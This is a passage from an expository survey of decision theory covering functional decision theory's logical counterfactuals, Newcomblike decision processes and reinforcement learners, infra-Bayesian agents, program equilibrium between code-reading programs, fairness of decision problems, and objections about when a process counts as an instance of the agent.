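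Soares and Fallenstein identify two obstacles to a graph with logical arrows. The first is finding the agent's algorithm in the world, since another machine may run it in a different programming language or in scrambled form. The second is that an opponent's move can depend on the agent's function even when the opponent is not a copy of the agent, and even a perfect detector of copies would miss this. Suppose the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. To calculate these values, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's move depends on both the agent's function and a source of chance.

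The second obstacle is working out what else changes when a function's output changes. This is clear for a program that calls the agent's function, but much less clear for one that never refers to the agent and instead uses a rough model of how such agents behave.

Both obstacles stem from the question of what it means to set a mathematical function's output to a value it does not have. FDT's intervention leaves the agent's code unchanged and sets the output to something the code does not produce, much as CDT sets an act that does not fit the agent's predisposition. The calculation works because the graph already specifies which other nodes depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operation that takes any logical sentence and describes what would be the case if it were true. They could not define one, so they made the graph an input to the theory. They call discovering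 these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is limited, because mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be almost certain of its own output and must still evaluate the alternatives. They also argue that the agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a particular prediction would change if its function returned something else, and that people already handle such questions fairly well.

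Supposing that the agent uses a different function, though possible, does not help, because Newcomb's predictor has examined its actual function. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent would have to suppose that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

Soares and Fallenstein are less confident that the problem has a solution. They ask which laws of logic would be violated if an algorithm output something other than what it actually outputs, and how that violation would affect other logical statements. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful, or that a satisfactory general method for answering them exists.

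## Environments that respond to the agent's act, policy or source code

FDT has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it does not return. Another approach leaves the agent out of the model. It describes the environment as a function with a gap where the agent belongs, and we fill the gap with one candidate after another and read off the payoffs. This requires no impossible supposition, because each candidate is a possible agent. The models differ in what goes into the gap:

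| The environment responds to | Formal model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Markov decision process | A robot pushing boxes |
| The policy | Newcomblike decision process | A predictor that knows how likely the agent is to take one box |
| The source code | Program game | Two programs that read each other before they move |

Each kind of environment includes the one above it as a special case, because the source code determines the policy, and the policy determines the acts or their probabilities.

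### When only the act matters

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and R(s, a, s′) gives a reward, which is a number. The earlier history makes no difference once we know s. A policy π may randomize here, so π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes a in s. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected value of

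r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards it receives at successive steps. This is a form of decision-theoretic planning. An MDP always has a best policy that never randomizes.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues pointed out that Newcomb's problem can be modeled as an MDP if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. The MDP has one state and two actions. A program that played this game many times would observe average payoffs close to EDT's expected payoffs and, if the predictor was accurate, would settle on taking one box.

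The model gives the correct averages but treats the contents of the box as a random effect of the act, which is also the flaw in the second of the four planning encodings.

### When the policy matters too

Bell and colleagues think a different version is more realistic for software. A program can make random choices that others cannot predict, but anyone who knows its code can work out the probabilities. They therefore define a *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP), in which the transition function T(s, a, π) and the reward function R(s, a, s′, π) take the policy π as an extra argument. What follows an action can then depend on how likely the agent was to take it, or on what the agent would have done in another state. Both functions are also defined for actions that π never takes.

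Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose that, as an experiment, the car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers do not know which it has chosen. Careful days will have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks better. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they will cut in front of the cars, and journeys will take much longer. The experiment did not show this effect because it varied the car's act but not its policy, so other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

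Newcomb's problem becomes an NDP with one state and small prizes. Let x be the probability that the policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with 10 with probability x and otherwise leaves it empty, and the transparent box always holds 5. The prediction is a separate draw from the agent's own probabilities, so the predictor knows the policy but not how the agent's coin will land. One-boxing then pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 10x + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

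x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This table shows both arguments about Newcomb's problem. Within each row, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, which is the dominance argument. Across rows, a policy's value increases with its probability of one-boxing, so the best policy always takes one box. The two sides can agree on every number in the table and disagree only about whether the agent chooses within a row or between rows.

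In some NDPs, every optimal policy randomizes. In Bell and colleagues' version of the story about Death, the traveler gets 10 for being in a different city from Death and 0 for being in the same one. Death knows the traveler's probability of choosing each city but not which city the traveler will choose. If the traveler stays in Damascus with probability x, the expected payoff is 20x(1 − x). This is 0 if the traveler always chooses the same city and reaches its maximum of 5 when x = 1/2.

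### Where a learner ends up

Many learning programs are *value-based*. They keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and after each step they move it towards the reward they received. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate. *ε-greedy* learners take a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. *Softmax* learners take every action with a probability that rises with its estimate, and favor the best one more strongly over time.

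Bell and colleagues show that these learners can converge only to *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. The condition comes from philosophical decision theory. Philosophers who use it distinguish a decision from the act it selects, and hold that a rational decision must still recommend that act after the agent has made the decision. In an NDP, the policy is the decision, and the action drawn from it is the act.

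In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Suppose a learner takes one box 90% of the time. Its reward averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both averages fall, but taking both boxes still yields 5 more. The learner ends up always taking both boxes for a reward of 5, although always taking one box would have given it 10.

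This result assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for every action, which requires it to keep trying all of them. If it stops experimenting, the actions it still takes only have to be equally good given the policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, because it takes no other action to compare. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough can therefore keep taking one box and collect 10 every time.

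Ratifiable policies can do even worse than they do in Newcomb's problem. In an example from Bell and colleagues, the first of two actions has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, and both rewards are reduced by 100 × (x − 1/2)², where x is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and gets an average reward of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first action, because its reward is always 1 higher than the second's, and gets −24.

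A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. The traveler's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which an ε-greedy learner never does unless it explores all the time. It stays in one city until its estimates favor the other, then moves, and Death follows. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a softmax learner cannot converge, because its estimates move it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

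Their simulations are more encouraging for some problems. They changed the traveler's payoff to 5 when Death finds him in Aleppo, which makes going there with probability 2/3 both the ratifiable policy and the best one. Softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner, where the learner gets 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The learners did not settle down in this game. The best policies are to play the same move every time, which always leads to a draw. None of these policies is ratifiable, because another move would win. For example, paper beats an opponent that always plays rock.

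Bell and colleagues leave open the possibility of learning optimal policies. A learner could in principle avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, but it would have far more values to estimate.

### The environment as a program that takes a policy

A formulation published in June 2026 makes the comparison between whole policies the definition of a good decision. The environment is a program, Env, that takes a policy and returns a utility. The policy is itself a program, which receives observations and returns actions. The agent chooses

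argmax Env(Policy), over all available policies.

Here is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor:

```
Env(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    if prediction = "one box":   opaque = 1,000,000
    otherwise:                   opaque = 0

    decision = policy()
    if decision = "one box":     return opaque
    otherwise:                   return opaque + 1,000
```

Putting "always take one box" into the gap returns 1,000,000, and "always take both" returns 1,000. The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins works the same way, since both moves come from calls to policy(). The definition does not refer to causal graphs or impossible outputs. The formulation is presented as a simpler account of FDT, but it is also close to UDT1.1 because it chooses a whole mapping. Env supplies the values that Dai left to mathematical intuition.

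The formulation also offers a diagnosis of CDT. To get the causal answer, we add a line after the second call to policy():

```
    decision = override
```

The override is an intervention at runtime, after the predictor has called policy(), so the predictor could not see it. If policy() returns "one box" and the override is "both boxes", Env returns 1,001,000. On this diagnosis, CDT and FDT are each right for a different environment, and the override is like a cosmic ray that strikes the agent's hardware after the prediction and turns one-boxing into two-boxing. An agent should take both boxes if it really could choose by such unforeseen events, but one box if it can only be the program that the predictor examined.

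This explains where the extra $1,000 comes from, but causal decision theorists can still accept the program without the added line as a full description of what happens, and use the override only to evaluate acts. They would also agree that somebody who installs a program *before* the prediction should install one that takes one box. Env(Policy) compares the results of installing different programs, so it gives the answer that both sides accept for that earlier choice. They disagree about whether an agent already standing before the boxes should use the same comparison.

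The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related suggestion about FDT, that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in this problem instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood about its own function. This is an ordinary supposition, since some possible agents do choose A. Filling the gap in Env with another policy does much the same. It also answers the worry that the predictor examined the agent's actual function, because the substitution changes the forecast along with the act.

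Filling the gap changes the forecast only because somebody wrote policy() for both the forecast and the agent's choice. If the forecast came from a separate program, such as Nesov's agent2(), filling the gap would leave it unchanged, and taking both boxes would again yield more. Before an embedded agent can compute Env(Policy), it has to find every part of the world that responds to its policy and mark each one as a gap. The formulation leaves open how to construct Env.

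Participants in an earlier forum debate disagreed about whether this is a defect. One preferred to give the world program a finished strategy as input, arguing that doing so keeps the question, the answer and the method of finding the answer separate. Another replied that a correct way to mark the agent's place may well exist, but that believing it exists does not help anyone find it.

Once the gaps are in place, the same calculation covers cases where the policy determines what the agent observes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a secret that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment with probability e, the two policies lose

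pay: $1,000

refuse: e × $1,000,000.

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At e = 0.09%, for example, refusing loses $900 on average. An EDT or CDT agent that has received the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays, which is why the blackmailer writes to it. An agent that chooses by policy refuses even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this looks odd, since an agent that refuses and still gets the letter will lose $1,000,000.

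### Sets of probability distributions

An agent still needs a model of its environment to evaluate a policy. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of possible environments, and the usual learning guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list. An agent that is part of its world cannot expect its list to include a complete description of that world. *Infra-Bayesianism* replaces each exact hypothesis with a set of probability distributions and evaluates a policy under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

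For example, suppose one slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent doesn't know where in these ranges the probabilities lie, and an adversary may change them before every pull. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second machine because it guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3.

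Averaging over each set instead would require another probability distribution. In episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022), Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, says that any kind of averaging leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees hold only for environments that match something in the prior. If the agent evaluates each set by its worst case, the environment only has to lie somewhere inside the set for the agent to get at least the utility it calculated.

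Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, turned the theory into a working program for small problems. Each member of a set is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. If f gives the reward of each history, the pair assigns the value

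λ × E_μ(f) + b,

and the set assigns the lowest value that any of its pairs gives. The set may depend on the policy, so we can write it Ψ(π). The agent then chooses the policy π for which the lowest value in Ψ(π) is highest. A predictor enters the model through this dependence on π.

The amount b matters when the agent observes something. A Bayesian agent drops the histories that its observation rules out. This agent also adds their expected reward to b, then rescales the whole set. If the set contains only one pair, the rescaling removes b, and the result is ordinary Bayesian updating. If it contains several pairs with different amounts b, the differences remain and can affect later choices. The rule is meant to keep the agent's choices after an observation consistent with the plan it would have made beforehand, which is also the aim of updateless theories.

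In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent takes one box with a probability p that it selects from a list of candidates. A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

g = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1, g equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.5 whatever the agent does. The policy is worth 10g + (1 − p), which increases with p if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. Neal's threshold is the same when the large prize is ten times the small one. In Aryal and colleagues' results, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above the threshold and both below it. The best policy earns $10 with a perfect predictor and $6 with a random one.

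The experiment confirms that the program computes what it should, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The agent starts with the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so, as Aryal and colleagues say, it has nothing to learn. It also doesn't need to consider a worst case. Any agent that compared policies by their ordinary expected value, including one that computed Env(Policy), would have made the same choices.

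Sets of distributions do make a difference in another of their experiments, which involves no predictor. One of two slot machines pays more often, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally costs the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent believed that 1% were, its median loss compared with the best possible play was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median loss was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6, so caution led to larger losses when the Bayesian agent's prior was right.

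### Games between programs that read each other

A predictor that knows only the agent's policy treats all programs with that policy alike, but an environment that can read the source code can treat them differently. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of a move. The programs can read one another's text, and each returns a move or a probability distribution over moves. A list of programs, one per player, is a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

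Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3, 2, 1 and 0). Tennenholtz's program is

```
if the other player's program = my program:   cooperate
otherwise:                                     defect
```

If both players submit the program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the original program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium in which both cooperate, even though they play only once.

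Tennenholtz's program compares the other player's text with its own and does not analyze what that text does, so the two programs cannot get stuck simulating each other. It also does not have to evaluate what would happen if it returned a different output. The players choose which program to submit, and this is an ordinary choice between texts. A player who follows CDT can submit Tennenholtz's program, because the text she submits causes the other program to cooperate. CDT and FDT disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma only once the programs are fixed and one of them has to decide.

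Tennenholtz generalizes the result to any finite game. A player's *threat point* is the highest average payoff she can secure when all the other players try to minimize it. Every combination of independent strategies that gives each player at least her threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. The programs play the agreed strategies if all their texts match, and punish any player whose text differs.

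This also covers unfair bargains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1. Suppose both players submit a program under which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then gets an average of 1 and player 2 gets 2.5. Neither can gain by switching programs, so this too is an equilibrium. The theory shows which agreements programs can enforce, but not which one the players will reach.

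Comparing texts is also fragile. If one program contains a few extra spaces, both programs defect, even though the spaces do not change what the program does. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview about program equilibrium, host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants instead wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a certain string, which was supposed to mean "I will cooperate with you". A program can contain the string and defect anyway, and Filan admits that the idea does not quite make sense if you think hard about it. He adds that such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can do only limited computation.

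FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, responds to what the other program does, not how it is written. A simpler program does this without proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but the probability that the chain is still going after n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The chain ends when one of the programs cooperates immediately, and all the others then copy that cooperation. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε. It can also reach a cooperative equilibrium with FairBot, even though their code is different.

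### A predictor weaker than the agent

The ability to read code and compute its consequences is usually an advantage. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses an apparent exception called "agent simulates predictor", which it credits to Gary Drescher. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and find out whether the opaque box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that could not run the predictor might have taken one box and received $1 million.

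The post constructs two formal versions using Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. Like Soares and Fallenstein's program, the agent checks the possible payoffs from best to worst, starting with $1,001,000, and takes the first action that provably leads to the payoff it is checking. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent does and fills the box only if it proves one-boxing.

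| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to a length limit | All of Peano arithmetic | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All of Peano arithmetic | ZFC, up to a length limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the upper row, the agent's search is finite, so a proof in Peano arithmetic can follow it step by step and establish the agent's choice. ZFC can prove that such a proof exists and that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The agent therefore has a short proof that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does, and from this it derives that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff.

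In the lower row, the predictor's search is the finite one. Peano arithmetic can retrace it and prove what the forecast is.

- If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. This is the first payoff on its list, so it takes both.
- If the forecast is two-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000 and finds no proof of a higher payoff, so again it takes both.

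This reasoning can be written as a short proof in ZFC. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. The agent loses the million because it has determined the prediction before it compares its actions.

A comment on the post suggests that two-boxing may be reasonable here, because the agent's formal system cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing and does not prove that it would pay a million.

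Another defense of two-boxing is that if the agent can compute the predictor's output beforehand, the predictor is no better than a rock with "two boxes" written on it, against which two-boxing is correct. Unlike the rock, though, the predictor reached its forecast by reasoning about the agent. If the agent had been the kind that takes one box for simple reasons, the predictor could have worked that out. One proposed remedy is for the agent to decide early, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. It is not clear how to define "early" in general, or how the agent should recognize the problems in which it does better by ending its deliberation.

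### Fair problems

Agents with better predictions can thus end up poorer, and so can agents that follow CDT in the original Newcomb's problem. In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the two-boxers' usual reply that the problem rewards irrationality. In their view, a rational person finds the opaque box empty because the predictor fills it only for irrational people, and she then does the best she can by taking both boxes.

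A problem can reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" that always picks the action whose name comes first alphabetically. A predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows this rule and punish everyone else, and nobody would conclude that the rule was rational. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million, however it reaches its decision. They also consider it circular to dismiss the success of one-boxers as a reward for irrationality, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

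A problem is called *fair* if the payoff depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. Formally, the environment is a function of the agent's source code, and the problem is fair if any two programs that return the same output for every input receive the same payoff. The code then affects the payoff only through the policy.

Suppose a game pays a dollar if the agent's source code, read as one long number, is prime. The game is unfair by this test, because adding a comment to a winning program can make its number even, which loses the dollar without changing the program's behavior. One forum participant denied that this is a decision problem. Another replied that a decision theory can handle it easily, because the payoff is the same for every action and the agent may do as it likes. The programmer does have a choice that matters, since she can change the comment until the number is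 prime.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor passes the test because the predictor uses only the code's output, even if it reads every line. The Prisoner's Dilemma against Tennenholtz's program fails because that program defects against a copy of itself that has extra spaces.

Agent simulates predictor is harder to classify. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* argues that the algorithm matters as well as the decision, since the predictor can forecast the actions only of agents below a certain complexity. Suppose two programs both take one box, one after a single step and the other after a computation too complex for the predictor to follow. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it is unsure, the first program gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. This is unfair by the test. But in a long series of such games, a predictor that learned from the earlier ones would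 eventually forecast one-boxing for both programs, however complex their code, so only the policy would matter in the long run.

The definition also counts some problems as fair that seem unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a stored copy of an FDT agent. The payoff depends only on the player's action, so the game meets the definition, but an FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent, but they do not know how to convert problems this way in general.

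*Identity and quining in UDT* discusses a similar family of "anti-Newcomb" problems, each aimed at a particular decision algorithm. In the one aimed at UDT, an agent that follows UDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a rival takes both and gets $1,001,000. One would expect these payoffs if the predictor filled the box according to what UDT would do, whoever was playing. A commenter on the post concludes that every algorithm must lose on some problems, because someone can always build a predictor against it.

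Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, and they have not found an intuitively fair one in which it does worse. The claim remains informal until someone defines exactly which problems are fair.

Even a perfect definition of fairness would not fully answer Gibbard and Harper's argument. Fairness guarantees that the payoff is a function of the policy, as in the table for Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5. A two-boxer can agree that the problem is fair and still insist that the agent faces a choice within one row, where taking both boxes pays 5 more. The appeal to fairness does rebut the suggestion that the predictor punishes people for being rational, since a CDT agent loses the larger prize because of what it does, not the theory it holds.

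Some participants doubt that fairness is worth defining. They argue that if doing well in problems like agent simulates predictor means doing badly in others, we should choose the theory with the best results across the problems an agent will actually meet. An agent could also have several theories and choose between them after working out which kind of problem it faces. But a predictor that reads the agent's code would then respond to the whole arrangement, including the rule for switching between theories.

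## What makes a part of the world an instance of the agent

A predictor that has the agent's source code can run an exact copy, run a translation into another programming language, or use a shortcut that gives the answer without running the program. It can also make mistakes. An agent that supposes its program returns "one box" has to know which of these forecasts to change along with its own act. In most accounts so far, whoever writes the world program or draws the graph decides this.

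### Four criteria

Let S be the agent program and x the input it actually receives, a description of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that S returns "one box" on x. We could count another process as computing the agent's decision if:

- it has the *same source code* as S, which is the test Tennenholtz's program applies to its opponent;
- a formal system can *prove that its output equals* S's, which is what Nesov's agent needs to know about a separately written predictor;
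- it *computes the same function*, returning what S returns for every input, as Dai's S′ does;
- it *returns the same output on x*, whatever it does with other inputs.

The table assumes that the short cut leads to a correct forecast.

| | Exact copy | Rewritten program | Short cut | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Provably equal output | Yes | If a proof exists | Depends on the short cut | No |
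| Same function on all inputs | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Same output on x | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nine times out of ten |

Requiring the same source code is too strict. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that used this test would take one box if the predictor ran an exact copy of it, but both boxes if the predictor first translated the copy into another programming language, even though both predictions are right for the same reason.

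Agreement with S on x alone is too weak a condition, because a stone with "one box" painted on it meets it. Suppose a machine fills the opaque box because the stone reads "one box". An agent that counted the stone as an instance of itself would conclude that the opaque box would have been empty if the agent had taken both boxes, and would give up $1,000 for nothing.

The proof criterion excludes the stone. To prove that the stone agrees with S, an agent would have to prove that S returns "one box", and an agent that searches through proofs of limited length normally cannot do that before it decides. But suppose S works out two payoffs by a long calculation and returns the option with the higher one, and the predictor has a faster way to get the same payoffs. One can prove that this short cut agrees with S without knowing which option wins, so the agent can use the proof while it is still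 deciding. The drawback, as with Nesov's agent, is that the agent misses any connection it cannot prove.

The third criterion excludes most shortcuts. A predictor that handles only Newcomb's problem and crashes on every other input does not compute the same function as S, though the crashes hardly matter to an agent facing Newcomb's problem. We could require agreement only on the relevant inputs, but if x is the only relevant input, the stone again qualifies as an instance.

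The predictor that is right 90% of the time needs a weaker relation than sameness, and we can't infer which one from its accuracy. It might run a copy of the agent and reverse the answer at random one time in ten. The forecast then depends on the agent's output, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Or it might know only which group the agent belongs to, in a population where 90% of people do what is usual in their group. The agent's output then makes no difference to the forecast, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

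### Subjunctive dependence

FDT rests on a version of the third criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function. Errors weaken this relation without removing it. For example, a cosmic ray might strike one of two calculators, but one's display is still good evidence about the other's.

Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this relation. A scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not count. The scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo may both be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one. The relation also does not require a common cause, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators that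 agree.

Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the letter A, from its tokens, the individual A's on a page. In these terms, a CDT agent intervenes on one token of its decision and an FDT agent intervenes on the type. FDT therefore needs a rule for sorting tokens into types. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT requires a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on the second missing theory, an account of *counterpossibles*, which are statements about what would be true if something impossible were true.

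### One variable or two

An early critic of UDT1 asked what justifies writing the same S in two places in a world program. Compare two ways to model Newcomb's problem:

```
World A:                     World B:
    prediction = S(x)            prediction = S1(x)
    act        = S(x)            act        = S(x)
```

S1 is a fixed program that in fact returns whatever S returns. The two models have the same physical causes and effects. The agent evaluates an option by supposing that S returns it and leaving the rest of the program unchanged.

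| What S actually returns | Option the agent considers | Payoff in World A | Payoff in World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The models give the same result for the action the agent actually takes, so no observation can distinguish them. They differ only about the other option, and this difference is the whole dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. The critic thought World A was the correct model but wanted to know why. If the modeler chooses it because the forecast ought to vary with the decision, the modeler has already assumed the answer that the theory should supply.

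One reply was that the world program is part of the problem statement, so a problem that can be translated into two programs with different payoffs is not fully specified. The critic answered that the physical description was complete, and that it left out only the consequences of the act the agent does not perform, which a decision theory should work out.

Dai replied that S is a fixed piece of code, not a variable. The agent cares about many world programs and uses its input to find out which of them call it. In a puzzle, we assume that Omega has already given the agent enough evidence about how the problem is built. The choice of model then no longer depends on a human author, but the agent's mathematical intuition still has to determine whether the output of S1 varies with the output of S. An agent that searches for proofs has a non-circular answer, but that answer is only as good as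 the proof criterion.

The objection applies equally to the single function node in FDT's graph. Demski replies that CDT has the same problem, since it also takes a graph as given without explaining how to find one. He also doubts that causal arrows are always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the other player than that the two run on separate computers. This shows that a learner could learn such links, but not that it would be right to act on them, which causal decision theorists deny.

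### Predictors that do not run the agent

Demski was responding to MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which raises three objections to basing choices on shared algorithms.

MacAskill's first objection is that most realistic predictors do not run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might rely only on where people come from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might instead know how the agent chose last time, or have painted the transparent box in the agent's favorite color. On the natural reading of FDT, these are mere correlations, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for the theory, because the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor works.

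Several commenters accepted the conclusion. If the predictor always fills the box for Scots and never for the English, no English person ever gets the million, so an English person has no reason to leave the $1,000. This agrees with Neal's advice to take both boxes from a statistical predictor. Demski added that the link may be partial. Suppose 10% of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children. An agent who read it could suppose that all those readers would have chosen differently, which might or might not be enough to change the forecast.

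The second objection is that FDT draws a sharp line between cases that differ only by degree. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also, by some blind process, causes money to appear in it. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person looks at the condition, works out what the agent will do and puts the money in. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can imagine a series of cases in between, in which the person understands less and less of what he is doing, and somewhere in the series FDT's recommendation has to change.

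Commenters replied that every theory has such jumps. A traveler who compares two hotels will switch from one to the other when a price changes by a cent. But at that point the two hotels are almost equally good, so the switch costs almost nothing. If dependence is all or nothing and the forecast is right 90% of the time, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to +$799,000. An agent can smooth the jump by being unsure whether the dependence holds. If it assigns probability r to the dependence, one-boxing is better when

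r × 799,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000,

that is, when r exceeds 0.125%. With these prizes, even a slight suspicion that the forecast depends on its function should lead the agent to take one box.

### Whether physics settles which function a process computes

That remedy assumes there is a fact for the agent to be unsure about, which MacAskill denies in his third objection. He imagines two calculators that are physically alike, except that the second, from a foreign country, displays a minus sign exactly where the first does not. If the sign means what it means to us, the second calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers and omit it for negative ones, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. In MacAskill's view, no physical fact determines which reading is correct. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation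 of it, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and taking two under another.

One commenter answered that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that a fixed translation turns each one's outputs into the other's, and that FDT needs only this. If an agent says "one box" and its simulation says "une boîte", the agent can compare "one box, une boîte" with "two boxes, deux boîtes". It can ignore differences in weight or speed because they do not affect the payoff. A similar answer is that the foreign calculator computes the ordinary sum and then adds a sign, so its display depends on the sum under either reading.

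These replies work well for the calculators. FDT requires two outputs to be reliably connected, but they don't have to share a meaning. In Newcomb's problem, how the predictor fills the box determines which output of the simulation leads to which payoff.

MacAskill also raises an objection that is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and there are a great many mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of them, the agent would have to suppose that, if it had chosen otherwise, that part of the economy would also have gone differently.

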